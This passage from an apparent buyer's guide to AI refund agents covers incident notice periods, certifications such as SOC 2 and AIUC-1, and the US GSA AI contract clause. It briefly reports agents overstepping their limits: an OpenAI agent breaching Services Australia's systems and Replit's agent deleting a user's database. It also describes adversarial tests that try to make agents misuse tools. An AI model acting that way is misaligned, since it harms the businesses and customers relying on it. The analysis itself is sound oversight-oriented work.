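Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The agency had logs, and after the notice its staff checked them to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. OpenAI also had records but read them only in a later review of billions of test and training runs. That review now covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs the company more than $500,000 a day.

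A retailer's log is small enough to search every night. The search could look for refunds to a card that wasn't used for the order, attempts to use a permission the agent doesn't have, and connections to systems outside an approved list. The last check would be the most useful against an agent that accesses somebody else's website when it shouldn't, which is a risk for both the retailer and the website's owner.

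### The incident history

An incident history is a dated list of what has gone wrong with the product and how the vendor responded. The retailer should ask for it with the other safety documents, covering the last 24 months, or since launch if that is shorter. Each entry should give the date the problem began, the date the vendor learned of it, the date it told those affected, the cause, the fix and the results of later tests of the fix. The list should include incidents at the model developer and the hosting company that affected the agent. Otherwise a vendor could leave out a case where its agent deleted a customer's data through a hosting company's interface.

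The buyer's request should also cover any fault that made the agent's records incomplete or wrong, even if customers didn't have to fix anything. Otherwise, a vendor applying Microsoft's reasoning could honestly leave a year of missing log entries off its list.

Vendors may object that a candid list makes them look worse than a rival who sends nothing. The retailer can reduce that problem by giving more weight to how quickly the vendor reported each incident than to the number of incidents. A vendor with six entries, each reported within two days, has shown that it looks for faults and reports them. A vendor with no entries should state in writing that it knows of no incidents, and the retailer can include that statement in the contract.

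The retailer can then check the list against public sources. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) is an entry in its AI incident monitor, and AI Incident Database's *Report 6238* (2025) reproduces Korman's article. Both exist because Korman published his findings, so if a search finds nothing, the retailer learns only that nobody has gone public. If the vendor is small and sells one refund agent, the retailer will probably learn more by calling two of the vendor's customers.

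### The notice period

A notice period sets how soon after an incident the vendor must tell the buyer. Its effect depends on when the clock starts, as the Medicare case shows. The US General Services Administration's contract clause sets a 72-hour limit. If that clock had started on 12 August, it would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. Only reading the records earlier could have done that.

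Late notice costs the retailer more as the agent handles more refunds. At 2,000 requests a month, the agent handles about 1,900 in 29 days, which is how long OpenAI took to give notice after documenting the breach. It handles about 200 in 72 hours and 67 in one day. The retailer could reasonably ask for notice within 24 hours when the agent has paid money wrongly, exposed customer data or stopped logging properly, because each further request can add to the damage. For other incidents, 72 hours is enough.

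The notice period should start when the vendor first has good reason to suspect an incident, not when it confirms one. OpenAI was still gathering facts four weeks after documenting the breach, and Services Australia took four days after reading the email to confirm the flaw. A vendor that must report suspicions will send some false alarms, but the retailer can tolerate a few if the first notice is short and gives the time, the systems involved and what the vendor doesn't yet know. The vendor can then send daily updates until it finds the cause.

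The contract should also set notice deadlines in hours, not business days. An Australian official, citing news reports, said OpenAI had promised to publish some incidents within six business days and others within 12. Those deadlines were for public reports, not for telling victims, but a retailer that accepted 12 business days could wait more than two weeks for notice while its agent kept paying refunds, including at weekends.

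The notice has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI wrote to an address for public tip-offs, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw the email. The retailer should give the vendor a contact name and a phone number that somebody answers at night, and ask the vendor to send a test alert during the trial. It should also ask for the vendor's own emergency number, since the retailer's staff may be the first to notice that a customer has been paid twice.

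## What outside checks cover: HubSpot's certificates and the AIUC-1 standard

The failure list, the escalation thresholds, the log and the incident history all come from the vendor, so a buyer has reason to ask who else has checked the agent. Vendors tend to answer with a certificate or an auditor's report. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, only five have no compliance standard on record, but 23 have no information on outside testing. A retailer buying a refund agent will therefore probably receive a certificate and will have to work out what it covers.

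### HubSpot Breeze

A business sets up a Breeze agent by filling in a template, without programming. By default, a person must approve the agent's actions, but an agent triggered by a data change can run in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues list compliance with SOC 2, Europe's privacy law (GDPR) and the US health privacy law (HIPAA), as well as a penetration test by the security company Packetlabs. They found no published method or results for the test.

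Packetlabs has published a short case study of its work for HubSpot. The work aimed to protect customer data and control staff access. The testers used an "assumed breach" approach, starting as if an attacker were already inside and looking at how far one could get. The case study gives no details of what they found and does not mention Breeze or any test of what an agent does.

Some of the missing detail may be in a report that isn't public. On its Trust Center, the company's page for security documents, HubSpot announces a 2025 report on an outside penetration test of its web application, including the language models behind its AI features. According to HubSpot, the report covers the scope, methods, main findings and fixes. HubSpot doesn't name the tester in the announcement, so this may or may not be the Packetlabs work. Customers can open the report, and others can after accepting a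 confidentiality agreement online.

Even a full and favourable report would not settle the retailer's main question. The retailer writes the returns rules into the template and connects its own order database, so the finished refund agent did not exist at the time of testing. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which can see all of the other's part.

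### What SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and a penetration test examine

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on whether a service company's controls meet criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), a public example from a research organisation that tests AI models, covers the design of the security controls on one platform on one day. A Type 2 report is stronger because the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over time. The table compares both types with the other checks that a vendor is likely to mention.

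| Check | What the outsider examines | Time covered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of a company's controls | One date | METR's testing platform, 1 August 2025 |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls worked | A period, often six or twelve months | HubSpot, 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Any company that develops or uses AI |
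| Penetration test | Whether testers can break in | The days or weeks of the test | HubSpot's web application, 2025 |

HubSpot runs its AI features on the same infrastructure and controls as the rest of its platform. Its 2025 SOC 2 report covers every feature generally available by 30 April 2025, including Breeze. The retailer should ask for the 2026 report, which HubSpot has since issued, because the 2025 report would not cover a tool released in May 2025.

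The accountants' criteria come under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. HubSpot's report covers security, availability and confidentiality. It doesn't cover processing integrity, the closest of the five to a refund agent's job, which concerns whether a system does its work completely, accurately and with authority. Including it would help only a little, because the auditor would still examine the company's procedures for catching errors, not the agent's decisions. For example, an auditor might check 25 former employees of the vendor and find that it cancelled all their access on time, in a month when the agent got 40 of the retailer's 2,000 refunds wrong.

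A report can also cover the wrong product. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* for Trade Promotion Management covers only that service, from November 2024 to April 2025, so it would not help a buyer of Agentforce. Bluleadz, a firm that serves HubSpot's customers, advertised its SOC 2 report under a headline about the "HubSpot Agentic Era", which a hurried buyer could easily take to mean that somebody had tested an agent. The report was a Type I, and Bluleadz explains that it concerned the design of the firm's own security and privacy processes on 27 January 2026.

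ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to manage its AI. The certifier checks that the company has these and follows them. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets competence rules for certifiers. The retailer learns from a certificate that somebody at the vendor is responsible for reviewing the refund agent's risks, but the certificate doesn't include the results of those reviews.

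A penetration test covers only an agreed set of systems for a limited time. HubSpot has a separate 2025 report on its corporate network, and a retailer that asked for "the penetration test" might receive that one. A test of an application with an AI model in it may include attempts to plant instructions for the model, which would be useful. But the testers are looking for ways to break in, so they have no reason to test how the model handles ordinary requests, such as a customer returning a gift.

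None of these checks covers every tool a customer connects, so HubSpot's certificates could all be accurate even when attackers reach customer data through one of those tools. In August 2025, attackers obtained access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot from the company Salesloft, and used them to reach the data of some HubSpot customers who had connected it. HubSpot says the fault was not in its core platform. It began looking on 26 August and at first found nothing. It found the unauthorised access on 5 September and told the affected customers on 9 September.

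### AIUC-1, a standard written for agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the retailer needs, because it applies to an identified agent and includes tests of what the agent does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, wrote it. Rune Kvist, a founder, compared the standard to SOC 2 in an interview with Fortune (2025), because SOC 2 gave young companies a way to win the trust of large customers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard, also names Stanford, MIT, the research organisation MITRE, Google Cloud and Cisco as contributors. HubSpot and Salesforce belong to the consortium behind it, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author is also a member. Their membership doesn't mean that their agents are certified.

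In July 2026 AIUC sent the AIUC-1 requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, along with its *Response to Consultation*. The standard has 51 requirements in force: 8 on data and privacy, 10 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on harm to society. Most call for policies, software safeguards or records. Six call for tests by outsiders at least every three months. The testers try to manipulate the agent and make it misuse its tools. They also look for harmful answers, off-topic answers, invented facts and any other high-risk output on the vendor's list of risks.

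AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The vendor must restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the rate or value of its transactions and keep records of its tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take forbidden actions, open restricted data and decide things outside its job. According to *Third-party testing of tool calls*, myctrl.tools' unofficial copy of this part of the standard, the test is mandatory and the report must include the method, the findings and the deadlines for repairs. The retailer can therefore ask a certified vendor for the latest tool-call test report by its number, D004.1.

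The standard is less demanding about safeguards that mattered in the earlier cases. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the company that sells the customer service agent Fin, lists weak escalation controls among the risks that the standard covers. But AIUC treats a person's approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, and the requirement for a way to pause or stop the agent as optional. The vendor has to log the agent's activity, but keeping a full record of each step and approval is optional, as is protecting the log against changes. A certified refund agent could still pay every refund below its limit without asking anyone, so the retailer should find out which optional items the vendor chose.

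The Cloud Security Alliance explains that certification begins with AIUC's staff helping the vendor fix gaps in its policies and software. They then test the agent, and an audit follows. The vendor repeats the audit every year. Schellman (2026), an American accountancy firm, announced in February that it had become the first accredited auditor. It collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional accreditation and says that auditors must review the agent's production code, settings and logs, far more than a buyer would normally see. Intercom, the company behind Fin, was among the first to obtain the certificate. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, Intercom was also a founding technical contributor to the standard.

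Schellman says certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios. That is many more than a retailer could run, but the total can be misleading. Suppose there were 3,000, divided equally among the six outside tests, and the agent withstood all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the 500 tool-call scenarios would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.6%. If many of the 500 were rewordings of one attack, the real limit would be higher. The limit would also apply only to attacks. If 40 of the retailer's 2,000 monthly requests are attempts at fraud, the tests are good evidence of how the agent handles those 40 but weak evidence of how it handles the other 1,960, which are ordinary refund requests.

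It is also unclear what counts as passing. The published requirements call for tests, a record of the results and follow-up on repairs, but they set no maximum failure rate. The notes to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, nevertheless claim that a vendor either passes thousands of hostile scans or doesn't. AIUC may apply its own pass mark when deciding on a certificate, and the retailer should ask what it was.

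### The interests behind the certificate

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, a practice that helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites Zack Korman, who found the gap in Copilot's log, as arguing that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), AIUC modelled the standard partly on Moody's ratings.

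The vendor has a good deal of control as well. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which system to submit and with which tools and data. It also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC helps clients fix gaps before it tests them, which makes their agents safer, but a company that has spent weeks preparing a client has a motive not to fail that client.

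AIUC's founders reply that insuring agents gives the company a reason to certify strictly, since it would bear the losses on agents it certifies. Rating agencies, by contrast, did not insure the bonds they rated. How strong AIUC's incentive is depends on the contracts. AIUC risks little on an agent that it certifies but does not insure. Other insurers may bear much of the loss, since TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers back the policy AIUC issued to ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voice products. Insurers also worry mostly about large claims. Forty wrong $40 refunds a month cost the retailer $1,600, which may never reach the policy's deductible.

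The ElevenLabs policy covers data leaks and financial losses from false statements by the AI. A duplicate payment after a time-out may not count as either. A retailer whose vendor mentions insurance should ask what the policy covers, how much it pays and to whom, because a policy that protects the vendor from lawsuits may pay nothing to a customer who does not sue.

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 share part of this weakness, since the vendor also chooses and pays the outside assessor, but someone other than the assessor writes the rules. AIUC discloses its commercial interest, says that certificates should never replace the buyer's own judgement, and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". That warning is fair, especially for AIUC-1, where one company does the recurring technical tests.

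### Laws on auditors

Some proposals would have governments supervise the private organisations that certify AI developers. In the main type, the state sets safety goals for the developers of the most advanced AI and licenses organisations that compete to certify them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. Because these proposals concern frontier developers, a company that builds a refund agent on somebody else's model would ordinarily fall outside them, although it might gain better evidence about the model.

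State legislators have also addressed audits in California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315. If a vendor cites one of these to support its certificate, the retailer should ask which provision applies to the vendor, whether it is in force, and from what date. A duty on large model developers or auditors would not require anyone to test a refund agent.

### Questions to ask about a certificate

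The retailer can learn most of what it needs by asking five questions about any certificate or test report. The entries below are invented examples for a refund agent that can pay up to $250 without approval.

| Question | A usable answer | An answer that settles little |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the outsider test? | Refund agent 4.2, with the name and version of its model and the date of its instructions | "Our AI platform" |
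| With which tools and permissions? | Read access to orders; refunds of up to $250 to the original card | "A representative configuration" |
| Who tested it, and who paid? | The tester's name, the vendor's payment and any other business between them | "An independent third party" |
| What failed? | 9 of 500 attempts at an unauthorised refund succeeded; none of 500 after a repair | "The agent passed" |
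| What change ends its validity? | A new model, payment tool or limit requires a fresh test before release, and the vendor tells the retailer | "Valid for 12 months" |

Vendors may hesitate over the question about failures. The retailer should tell them that a report with nine successful attacks and a repair is often more useful than a clean one, since it shows that the tester could find something. The audit report behind an AIUC-1 certificate runs to about 100 pages, according to Zeno.FM, so the retailer has plenty to ask for. Zeltser advises buyers to also request the evidence from the latest quarterly test and to look more closely at the safety and society requirements, some of which a vendor can satisfy with documents alone. The main evidence for the two society requirements, for instance, is the model developer's own test results.

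The question about changes is the hardest to settle. Under AIUC-1, the vendor must decide which changes need approval, such as a new model, a material change to the agent's instructions, or a 10% shift in its test scores. The vendor approves these changes internally, and this requirement doesn't oblige it to tell customers. If the vendor changed the model the day after a quarterly test, the retailer could process 6,000 requests before the next test.

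AIUC's advice to financial institutions is broader than its own requirement. AIUC lists changes to permissions, transaction limits, approval thresholds, connected systems and types of customer as reasons to reassess. It generally prefers retesting only the parts that a change affects, which keeps the cost down. The retailer could copy the list of changes into its contract, though it would make some of those changes itself. If it raises the agent's limit from $250 to $500, it is no longer running quite the same agent that the outsider tested, even though the vendor has changed nothing.

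A vendor that describes itself as "aligned with AIUC-1" or "AIUC-1 ready" may have done no more than assess itself. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), for example, includes a six-question self-assessment, which it labels an informal check and not a certification. The retailer should therefore ask for the certificate and the auditor's name.

### False assurance and the buyer who cannot test

A certificate can leave a buyer worse off than having none if the buyer stops checking because of it. Kuehnert and colleagues found public agencies falling back on SOC 2 reports, and a retailer might rely on AIUC-1 in the same way and deploy an agent without first testing it on old refund requests. The retailer would then learn from customers that its database files gifts under the giver's name. Test scenarios written for all customer service agents are unlikely to reveal that problem. AIUC itself told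 the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly set up and controlled.

Defenders of certificates can answer that most buyers could not do better on their own. A mid-sized retailer has nobody who can write thousands of attacks on a language model, and few vendors would let it read their production code. Without a certificate, it would often have only the vendor's word, which is weaker evidence than an outsider's imperfect test. To get the certificate, the vendor also has to produce records that it might never have written for one small customer.

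Outside tests are more useful to a retailer for attacks than for ordinary mistakes. A hidden instruction that fools the agent at one shop will probably fool it at another where it has similar tools and permissions, so a competent outsider's results carry over and the retailer can spend less of its own time testing for attacks. Ordinary mistakes come from the retailer's own rules, data and customers. The retailer needs no specialist to find them, because its clerks have already decided thousands of refunds and can compare the agent's proposals with their own decisions. A small buyer may therefore be unable to test for attacks itself, but it can probably test everyday refunds.

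Buyers could also share the cost of a test. AIUC's response mentions pooled audits, in which several financial institutions examine one supplier together. Ten customers of the same vendor could each pay $3,000 toward a $30,000 test (an invented price), choose the tester themselves and include the cases that worry them. The vendor would have to agree to give the tester access, and the retailer will get that agreement most easily before it signs.

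## A government buyer sets terms: the GSA clause of October 2026

The US government can make its terms a condition of sale, and in 2026 it set some for AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies use to buy commercial products, issued clause GSAR 552.239-7001 on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It covers chatbots and document tools built on LLMs as well as agents. An agency that buys an agent under the clause gets a summary of the agent's recorded steps, notice of security incidents within 72 hours and the right to stop using the product at any time. The clause does not entitle the agency to any of the four safety documents before it signs.

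### From the March draft to the final text

On 6 March 2026, GSA published a draft clause alongside a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, its set of long-term contracts with commercial suppliers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates an earlier version to January. The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to purchases of "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA did not define that term, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026). The draft banned AI components made or controlled by non-US companies and made the contractor, the company that signs with the government, responsible for every business that directly or indirectly supplied the AI.

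The March draft also barred the AI from refusing work on the basis of the vendor's own policies. GSA's definition of output included any action the system takes, so the rule could have applied to an agent that declined to make a payment. Because refusals are one of an agent's safeguards, a buyer who borrows wording from this draft should leave out the ban on them.

Suppliers criticized the ban on foreign components. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to the government, said companies have little or no ability to verify where open-source models come from. TechNet (2026), a technology industry association, objected that the clause overrode commercial terms in contracts designed for commercial products. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned suppliers that they might have to answer for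 an AI company with which they had no contract and which they could not compel to act. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) called the requirement for human oversight, the duty that matters most for agents, "strong and necessary" and wanted GSA to make sure that people could exercise that oversight in practice.

GSA extended the comment period by two weeks, to 3 April, and took the clause out of that Schedule update. On 17 June it published a second version, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which no longer banned foreign components. Comments were due by 3 August. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, welcomed the move to risk-based screening of foreign ownership and the protection of contractors' intellectual property. It still considered some of the supplier duties unworkable for developers of open-weight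 models, which anyone can download and run.

Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that more than 75 comments arrived. Palantir and Nvidia both argued that the draft put duties on the wrong company. Palantir, whose platform runs other developers' models, objected to answering for models it does not control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected to duties on publishers of open models, arguing that they may never receive government data. BSA, a software industry association, sided with companies in Palantir's position because most of the duties concern measures that only the original model developer controls.

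Each objection is reasonable, but accepting both might have left GSA with nobody to hold to the duties. GSA kept the contractor responsible, but the final text changed the rule for suppliers. The contractor must pass the duties on only to those that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI and also handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this over the summer. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," its chief external affairs officer wrote in a comment quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

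| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM will process government data | An LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign AI | Banned | No ban; screening by risk | Contractor uses US systems as far as possible and discloses changes made for foreign governments |
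| Suppliers | Contractor answers for all of them | Duties attached to four supply-chain roles | Duties passed to suppliers that do AI work and handle government data |
| Security incidents to report | Confirmed or suspected | Any that affect a contractor or third party handling government data | Those that affect the LLM in use and may affect government data |
| Government may suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

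Much of the public argument concerned political bias. Earlier drafts required the AI to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a 2025 executive order. The final text mostly replaces them with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with *‘Hallelujah’*, which became the headline of Will (2026). But the government may still test a product for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that meant. A private buyer has the same problem if it reserves a right to test for something it has not defined, because the vendor can dispute any result.

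### What an agency can demand once it has bought an agent

Suppose a federal agency buys the refund agent to repay visitors who cancel campsite bookings. The product must give the agency "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability for the contracted use, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. If the product retrieves documents, reasons or acts in steps, it must also supply a summary of the steps it records. The agency gets this summary through a documented API, in an administrative audit trail that it can read through the API, and in the user interface if there is one.

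The API is the most useful of these because it lets the agency copy the record every night and match it against the payment company's statement without the vendor's help. With only a screen, staff would have to open cases one at a time.

The clause also sets several notice deadlines. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of them, and FedScoop reports the seven-day limit. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

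| Event | When the contractor must tell the agency | Example for the campsite agent |
|---|---|---|
| Material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours of actual knowledge | The required audit trail stops working |
| Incident affecting government data in the LLM | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until it is over | A stranger reads visitors' messages |
| Material change, such as a new model | 30 calendar days beforehand | The vendor plans to replace the model |
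| Model developer withdraws a model | Within 5 business days of hearing from the developer | The developer announces a closing date |
| Change that materially weakens safeguards, performance or truthfulness | Within 7 calendar days | An update makes the agent accept more false claims |

With thirty days' notice, the agency can run 200 old requests through the new model before it pays any visitor. A seven-day notice is much weaker because it can arrive after the change. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the problem. If the contractor identified it on the day of the update, the agent could handle about 470 requests before the agency heard, and more if the contractor noticed later.

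The March text also required the contractor to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new models side by side, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor, and to describe any new limitations when a change weakened safeguards. The retailer could copy both requirements. Its clerks could then compare the two models' answers to the same refund requests, which is easier than judging the new model alone.

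### The 72-hour rule

The contractor has 72 hours to report a security incident after discovering it. For a breach of the clause itself, the 72 hours start when the contractor has "actual knowledge", so a company that doesn't check its own audit trail has nothing to report. The retailer can ask for the 72 hours to start when the vendor knew or should have known of the breach.

Reporting delays can also add up. A model developer may discover an incident before the vendor does, and The Legal 500 notes that a contractor may depend on its provider to learn of one. If the developer takes 72 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor takes another 72 to tell the agency, the agency learns of the incident six days after the developer did, and the agent has handled about 400 more requests. The buyer can shorten this delay by requiring the vendor's suppliers to report to the vendor within 24 hours.

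Many of an agent's ordinary mistakes do not count as incidents. GSA limited the final rule to incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, according to a comparison of the June and final texts on Mondaq (2026). If the campsite agent deleted the bookings database, as Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the contractor would have to report it. If the agent paid 40 visitors twice, the contractor could argue that the data was accurate and secure and only the payments were wrong. The retailer's own notice clause should therefore name wrong payments.

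The contractor must also preserve evidence for 90 days. The March draft required it to keep logs and other records of the incident, and counted the 90 days from the incident rather than its discovery. If that rule had applied to the Medicare breach of 19 June, the duty would have ended on 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw. A buyer should start the 90 days on the date of the notice instead.

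Some contractors already report security incidents under other federal rules, including those of FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. They may reuse those reports if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer, the official in charge of the purchase, gets a copy at the same time. This is a sensible concession because the agency loses nothing and the vendor's staff can spend the first three days on the incident instead of a second form.

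### Testing, suspension and suppliers

The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. The most useful detail was in the March draft, which let agencies test the product at any time, as they had configured it, with their own test questions, and required the contractor to supply an interface for running them. Most of the outside evidence described earlier concerns a bare model or a vendor's standard set-up. Under the draft, the agency could test the campsite agent on its own awkward cases, such as a booking that one visitor made and another paid for.

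That draft also let GSA withhold its test questions and methods from the contractor. This stops a vendor from tuning its product to the test, but it makes a disputed failure hard to settle. The retailer could keep most of its 200 test cases secret and give the vendor every case that the agent fails, so the vendor can see what to fix.

The final text strengthened the agency's right to suspend, which no longer depends on unresolved performance problems. If the agency ends the contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay towards the cost of removing the product, up to 25% of the order. The right to suspend is only a legal power, so the agency still needs a stop control that works on this one agent.

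Passing contract duties down to suppliers is called flow-down. If the vendor sends visitors' messages to a model developer's servers, the developer handles government data, and the contractor must bind it to the relevant parts of the clause. If the vendor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the model's publisher sees no messages and takes on no duties. This rule works well for protecting data, which is the clause's main purpose, but less well for safety. The publisher may know of weaknesses in its model, but the clause doesn't require it to disclose them to the contractor, so the vendor has to test for them or rely on whatever the publisher has made public.

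The contractor must use its "best efforts" to check suppliers before choosing them and to oversee them afterwards. According to the law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor can show this with flow-down clauses, written statements from suppliers and a record of its checks. The Legal 500 adds existing audit and certification reports. An agency can therefore receive a file of suppliers' own statements and existing certificates, none of which has to mention refunds. According to Mondaq, the final text still refers to the four supply-chain roles from June but no longer defines them, so a dispute over who owed what to whom could depend on an undefined word such as "integrator".

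### What the wording leaves out

A complete log would let the agency reconstruct a disputed refund step by step, but the clause requires only a summary of the steps the product records. If the campsite agent logs payments but not the policy documents it read, a summary with one line per payment could comply. The more demanding March draft required a summary of the agent's actions and decision points, the reason for choosing one model over another, and the sources the agent had retrieved, with links and relevant excerpts. Under that version, the agency could have seen which cancellation rule the agent had applied.

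GSA also clarified that contractors do not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had objected in August that contractors cannot compel model developers to disclose intermediate steps at the level the draft required. Buyers lose little without that explanation, since an agent's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. They would lose more without the retrieved sources, which a clerk can check.

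"Commercially reasonable" is the loosest phrase in the duties on agents. A vendor whose platform can only stop all its agents at once might argue that a separate switch for each would be unreasonably expensive, and the agency would have to show otherwise. The agency's best protection is the rest of the sentence, which ties the means of oversight to the use in the contract. If the order describes the use as "refunds of up to $250, with a person approving anything larger", a product that can't hold a $300 refund for approval doesn't offer reasonable oversight of that use. The vendor could defend the same product much more easily if the order said only "customer service support".

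The March draft counted metadata and logs as Data Outputs, which belong to the government, but the final text excludes them, according to Mondaq. The agency can read the audit trail during the contract, but it cannot assume that it owns the underlying logs or can keep them when it changes vendors. It may still have a claim to some logs, because the final text also protects records that exist only because the government used the product and that reveal how it works. A log showing which visitors an agency refunded might qualify. An export right like the one recommended earlier for the retailer would avoid the question if it let the buyer keep the copy.

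The clause does not apply when the LLM is only incidental to the product, or when the contractor uses it internally and the government neither buys nor gets access to it. A payroll system with an AI help box would probably be exempt on the first ground. The second exemption is riskier for buyers. If an agency hired a call centre to handle cancellations and the call centre's staff used a refund agent, the contractor could describe the agent as an internal tool. The contracting officer can still apply the clause, but only if they know the agent exists. A retailer that outsources its refunds should ask the call centre whether an AI agent makes or proposes any of the decisions.

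### Which of the four documents the clause requires

The clause reads as a list of a contractor's duties, and the March draft defined the contractor as the company that has entered into the contract. A company that is still bidding has no duties under it. Under that draft, the contractor had up to 30 days after award to disclose even basic information about which AI systems it uses, unless the contracting officer asked for it earlier.

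| Document | Before award | After award |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode list | Not required | Not required by name; the agency may ask for some documentation |
| Escalation thresholds | Not required | Not required; the product must offer means of oversight, and the agency has to set the thresholds |
| Audit trail specification | Not required | No specification, but a summary of recorded steps and a documented API |
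| Third-party validation | Not required | Not required for the agent's behaviour; certificates can show that suppliers protect data |

*What the clause itself requires. A contracting officer can ask for more in a particular purchase.*

The failure mode list needs the closest reading. The March version let agencies ask for system cards, known limitations and performance figures, among other documents. The final clause still lets them ask for documentation and testing methods, Will reports, but ties these to the "unbiased AI principles" whose list GSA had cut. Methods for detecting political bias would not show whether the agent pays visitors twice. An agency that wants the rest of the March list should check each item against the final text. Wiley adds that where compliance depends on how an agency sets up the product, the contractor must supply guidance, documentation and technical capability.

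The March draft covered only "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never tested its refund agent would have had nothing to hand over and would not have been in breach. This could be common, since few vendors in the AI Agent Index had published internal safety results. GSA's wording suits a buyer who thinks the evidence exists and wants to see it, but it does not require vendors to create it.

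The agency can ask for all four documents when it invites bids, and the clause does not replace that step. For agents, the clause is most useful after signing, because its terms are strong on notice, testing and suspension but weak on the evidence an agency needs to decide whether to buy the agent.

### The trade-secret objection

The March draft let the government ask how the AI makes decisions, including its "logic, and operational parameters". Vendors can fairly object that the written instructions telling a refund agent how to weigh a claim may have taken months to refine, and that a rival who obtained them could copy them in an afternoon. Public records requests add to the risk, as the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study feared.

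GSA first answered by offering confidentiality. Vendors would hand over documents under suitable protections, and the government could not disclose them unless the law required it. The June draft added an exemption for trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA has since rewritten much of that draft, so a vendor or agency should check that the exemption is in the final text before relying on it. The final text confirms that contractors keep ownership of the software, settings, workflows and know-how they bring to the contract. This only partly answers the objection, since a vendor's instructions can lose their value when a competitor reads them, even if the vendor still owns them.

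A confidentiality agreement is much better for the buyer than an exemption, because the buyer still sees the document. Under an exemption, the vendor decides what counts as secret, and the buyer cannot easily challenge that decision without having read the page. A vendor with a poor failure rate would be tempted to call that rate a trade secret.

The retailer needs the agent's failure rates, its escalation thresholds and the list of events in the log. The vendor can provide these without revealing how the agent works. For example, the retailer can learn that the agent paid twice in 6 of 200 simulated time-outs without seeing the vendor's instructions, model settings or source code. Thresholds are sensitive because a fraudster who knew that the agent pays anything under $250 would ask for $249. That is a good argument for keeping them from the public, but not from the retailer, whose money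 is at stake. If a vendor still insists on an exemption, the retailer can require it to list each item it withholds and give a reason. The retailer can also have a lawyer or outside tester read the disputed pages and report only whether they contain anything that affects the purchase.

### When the clause reaches existing contracts

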